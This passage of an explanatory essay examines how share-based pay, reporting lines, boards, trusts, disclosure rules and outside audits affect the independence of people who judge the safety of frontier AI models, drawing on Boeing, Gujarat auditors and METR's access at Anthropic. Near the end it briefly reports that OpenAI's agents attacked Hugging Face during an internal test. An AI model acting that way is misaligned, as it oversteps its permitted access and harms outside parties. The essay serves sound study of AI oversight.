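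Paying evaluators a cash salary leaves a bigger problem, which is the shares they already own. Someone who joined in 2023 may hold shares worth many times her salary. She would have to sell those as well, and a lock-up may prevent her from doing so for months. Cash salaries for evaluators also don't change the incentives of the executives who make the final decision.

Taking away evaluators' shares might make their warnings less effective, because colleagues would no longer see them giving up money to recommend a delay. Colleagues might also trust an evaluator less if they saw her as an inspector rather than one of them. Whether this loss of influence would outweigh the reduction in bias depends on whether dangerous models get through because evaluators fail to recognise them or because nobody listens to the evaluators' warnings.

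| Invented example | Paid in shares | Paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models the evaluator recognises | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Share of her warnings the company acts on | 80% | 50% |
| Dangerous models stopped | 48 | 45 |
| Models stopped if the company acts on 80% of warnings in both cases | 48 | 72 |

On these numbers, shares do slightly better until the company fixes how it responds to warnings. It could do so by deciding in advance how it will act on each finding, so that its response doesn't depend on how popular the evaluator is. This is easier to do for test scores than for vague worries.

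The example probably overstates how much paying evaluators in cash would help. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers on a flat fee still leaned towards their clients, and an evaluator on a cash salary still wants to keep her job. Cash pay is worth trying because it costs little and removes one obvious reason for doubt, but it is unlikely to fix most of the problem.

A company could instead reward evaluators years later if their judgements turn out to be right. But evaluators would need an income in the meantime, and a warning that prevents a disaster may never be proved correct, because the disaster doesn't happen. As with rewards for whistleblowers, a large prize would also give evaluators a financial reason to find dangers.

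### A separate chain of command

An evaluator's career usually depends on a manager who may also be responsible for the launch. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident's investigators recommended that NASA create a separate engineering authority to decide on exceptions to technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. The equivalent at an AI company would be a testing team that reports to a board committee, which would also set the team's pay and decide its promotions.

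Such a team could also have a veto over releases. But people who get blamed for accidents and no credit for launches may block too much. A company could limit this by letting the team stop a release for 30 days, after which the board could overrule it only by giving written reasons. The company would then have to debate the team's objections, but the team would not have permanent control of the product.

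Boeing is a difficult case for the idea that a company's own experts can serve the public. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees had a formal duty to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

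According to the US House transportation committee's report *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required it. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such representatives who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

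The 737 MAX crashes also had causes other than conflicts of interest. Boeing's engineers wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault, and the FAA didn't fully understand how powerful MCAS had become. American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the previous decade, when the FAA was already delegating certification work to manufacturers. In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended this system as effective. The FAA's acting head had told Congress that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

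Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each representative and made it illegal for the company to interfere with their work. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing's new arrangements had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. So a legal duty to the public and a new reporting line had not fully protected the representatives, who still worked for Boeing. Evaluators at AI developers have no such duty, and in the United States no regulator has to approve their conclusions.

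### Boards and trusts

Directors without shares can dismiss a chief executive who ignores safety, but people with shares may still get the decision reversed. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors, who owned none, removed Sam Altman, saying that they had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff with valuable equity brought him back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Their equity may not have been the main reason, since many may have liked Altman or disliked the board's thin explanation.

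OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints and can remove the directors of the company that sells the models. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety.

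These are strong powers on paper, but when the Associated Press asked Kolter that November whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company after the reorganisation, a stake then worth around $130 billion, so the money it can give away depends on OpenAI's success. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the company's structure got in the way of a share sale.

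Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company but has the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it gave the Trust this power because being a public benefit corporation doesn't make a company's directors accountable to the public.

The Trust has to work through those directors. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said the Trust couldn't remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus also says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a release dangerous, they would have to persuade their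 directors or replace them. The release could happen before they managed either, and the Trust normally hears about releases only afterwards.

The trustees' expertise is mostly in fields other than AI safety. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Both bodies would probably have to rely on staff to explain a difficult test result.

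People have also argued since the Trust's early days about who could overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

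The 2026 share structure moved much of this power from investors to insiders. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Four of the seven can decide how to use it. Lichtenberg reports that if no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Other employees receive shares that let them vote on a few protected matters, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

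If he is right, outside investors can't easily force Anthropic to be reckless. But the people who could overrule the Trust include founders with about $21 billion each, on average, and employees with large holdings. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees tried to act because they thought the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

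If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special votes disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust's share doesn't expire, so the Trust would then be much harder to overrule. But that could be decades away, and Anthropic expects the most important decisions about AI much sooner.

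### Why disclosure may not be enough

Companies often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it, and Anthropic's prospectus discloses a great deal. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects people who rely on advice. One participant guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Another participant, acting as adviser, inspected the jar closely and suggested a figure.

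Advisers who were paid for the accuracy of the guess suggested about $16 on average. When they were paid more for a high guess without the guesser knowing, the average suggestion rose to about $20. When the guesser knew about the payment, it rose to about $24. Guessers discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not by enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and disclosure left them worse off.

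Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, or because they felt that disclosing the conflict entitled them to. But Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to refuse, so that they had nothing to report. A rule that made evaluators publish their shareholdings might therefore work best at a company that also let them take cash instead of shares.

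Disclosure is also more useful to people who can act on it. A patient who learns that her surgeon owns part of the company that makes an implant can ask another surgeon. Customers and governments usually can't get a second opinion on an unreleased model, because nobody outside the developer has examined it closely enough.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the judge comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant picked its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

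Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a common fund. Other engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

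Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

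Many of the old readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were often inventing them, so the experiment is stronger evidence about dishonesty than about the sincere bias in the critics' third premise. The researchers also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements.

Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because an engineer could measure the same chimney again. An outside team could similarly rerun a sample of a developer's hacking tests and compare the scores. But no measurement can show whether a model's benefits justify a small chance of catastrophe, so the team couldn't check that judgement the same way. The Gujarat design would therefore improve the numbers in a system card more than the conclusions staff draw from them.

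Developers could fairly easily fund a common pool of evaluators. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise more than $67 million a year. At $500,000 each, including overheads, that would pay for more than 130 evaluators. An outside body could assign them to developers, so no developer could drop a strict one.

### Outside evaluators and their access

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that self-evaluation by developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". They cite aviation as an industry that doesn't accept a manufacturer's own word that its product is safe, but the 737 MAX shows that the industry relies on manufacturers more than this suggests. Their better argument is that internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not notice how a chatbot's reply would look to a child or a confused elderly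 person. Outside experts could help with that even if every employee were perfectly impartial.

Outside evaluators of AI models mostly don't depend on developers for pay, but they do depend on them for access. An AI developer can refuse to let an evaluator in, unlike the plants in Gujarat, which couldn't turn an auditor away. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models", so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Some testers said that they now had days with a new model instead of weeks. Several may also have to share one connection to it, which limits how much testing each can do.

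Even a cooperative developer usually decides what its reviewers see. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks, METR received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the company's internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This is much more than the public gets, but it all came from Anthropic. If staff had overlooked a problem, it would probably have been missing from their documents and answers too.

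Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff, could look for such problems. In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring some into Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

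The terms are much better than those of METR's earlier review, because Anthropic can no longer stop METR from publishing. It can still require METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can tell the public what kind of information it had to remove and whether it agreed with the removal.

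Anthropic compares this to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away. The scale also differs, since Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or almost 900 for each embedded evaluator. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people could still find a serious problem if they chose well where to look, but if they said nothing about a particular model, that wouldn't mean they had checked it thoroughly.

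Other evaluators have weaker guarantees of independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, directly for its work. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, so it could lose far more than this one contract by publishing a harsh report. In an open letter, some evaluators said that anyone embedded in a developer should have no other major commercial dealings with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

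Evaluators also need staff who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. But Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI would learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would help.

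### How much assurance an audit gives

"Independent audit" can mean a few days of testing or months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

At Level 1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The best AI audits had reached only this level by January 2026, when the proposal came out. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation, including models that only staff use. At Level 4, the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term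 goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's work inside Anthropic probably comes close to Level 2, because METR's staff can investigate for themselves and assess the company's practices as well as its models. A Level 1 audit addresses the critics' concern less well, because a biased employee could still choose which results the auditor sees.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. For example, if a company changes its bioweapons filter a week after an audit, the finding that the filter works should lapse. To protect auditors' independence, they suggest standard contracts that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. They propose an "auditor of auditors", like the board that has overseen the accountants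 who audit listed American companies since the Enron scandal.

### What governments require

No American federal law requires a frontier developer to let outsiders judge the safety of its products. In the White House accord of September 2026, President Trump encouraged AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and the largest developers agreed. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC notes that it left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to.

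California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois legislators proposed a similar requirement in a 2025 bill, HB 3506. An auditor would check every year whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, but not whether the protocol was strong enough.

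A developer that signs the European Union's Code of Practice must have qualified outsiders evaluate a new model for the most serious risks. The developer can skip this if the model is similar to one that is already acceptably safe, or if it has searched for a suitable evaluator without finding one. The second exception is reasonable while experts are scarce, but it gives developers an incentive not to search very hard. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has also been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses.

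| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | Random draw | Common fund | The law | Auditor reports to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, with narrow redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Faculty has narrower rights than METR |
| White House accord | The developer | Left open | The developer | Left open |
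| California, SB 53 | No outside judge required | – | – | – |
| Illinois, 2025 bill | The developer | The developer | The developer, as a legal duty | The developer, with redactions |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer, as a commitment | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| EU AI Office's own evaluations | AI Office | Public money | The law | AI Office, protecting trade secrets |

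The AI Office's own evaluations are the only arrangement for AI in the table in which the developer controls none of the four answers. They will be useful only if the Office has people who can find what the developer's staff missed. METR has weaker legal protection, but it has years of experience with these models and six people already on site.

### What outside review costs

Outside review can delay a release, and in the earlier invented example a month's delay cost the company $5 billion. Embedded evaluators can work alongside the company's own testers, so they should cause less delay than outsiders who start when the model is finished. Starting early also makes sense for safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote in a post on X quoted by Axios that a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face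 during an internal test.

Companies also worry about leaks, since a rival or foreign government could target anyone who knows how a model works. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small internal group may see. However, Reuters cites a source familiar with past negotiations who said that developers and evaluators argue over information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to a model's risks. A model's architecture could be one example, and Anthropic withholds it even from METR.

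Few people are available to do independent testing. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Governments, non-profits and developers compete for the same specialists, and developers can offer them shares. Testing is also becoming more expensive. One evaluator told Axios that a realistic hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. If governments made audits compulsory before there were enough good auditors, people who didn't understand a model might certify it.

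Finally, auditors can come to favor the companies that pay them. Credit-rating agencies offer a comparison. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's then gave higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging companies in 1974.

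Evaluators can become too close to developers even when developers don't pay them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI, and people in this small field often know one another and may later want jobs at each other's organizations. But Barnes says she was one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and left partly because she thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. Her background gives her knowledge that few regulators have, along with friendships and opinions that could bias her for or against OpenAI.

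*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits, but several of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain money and influence if audits became compulsory. This interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but someone other than the evaluators should write the rules for evaluators.
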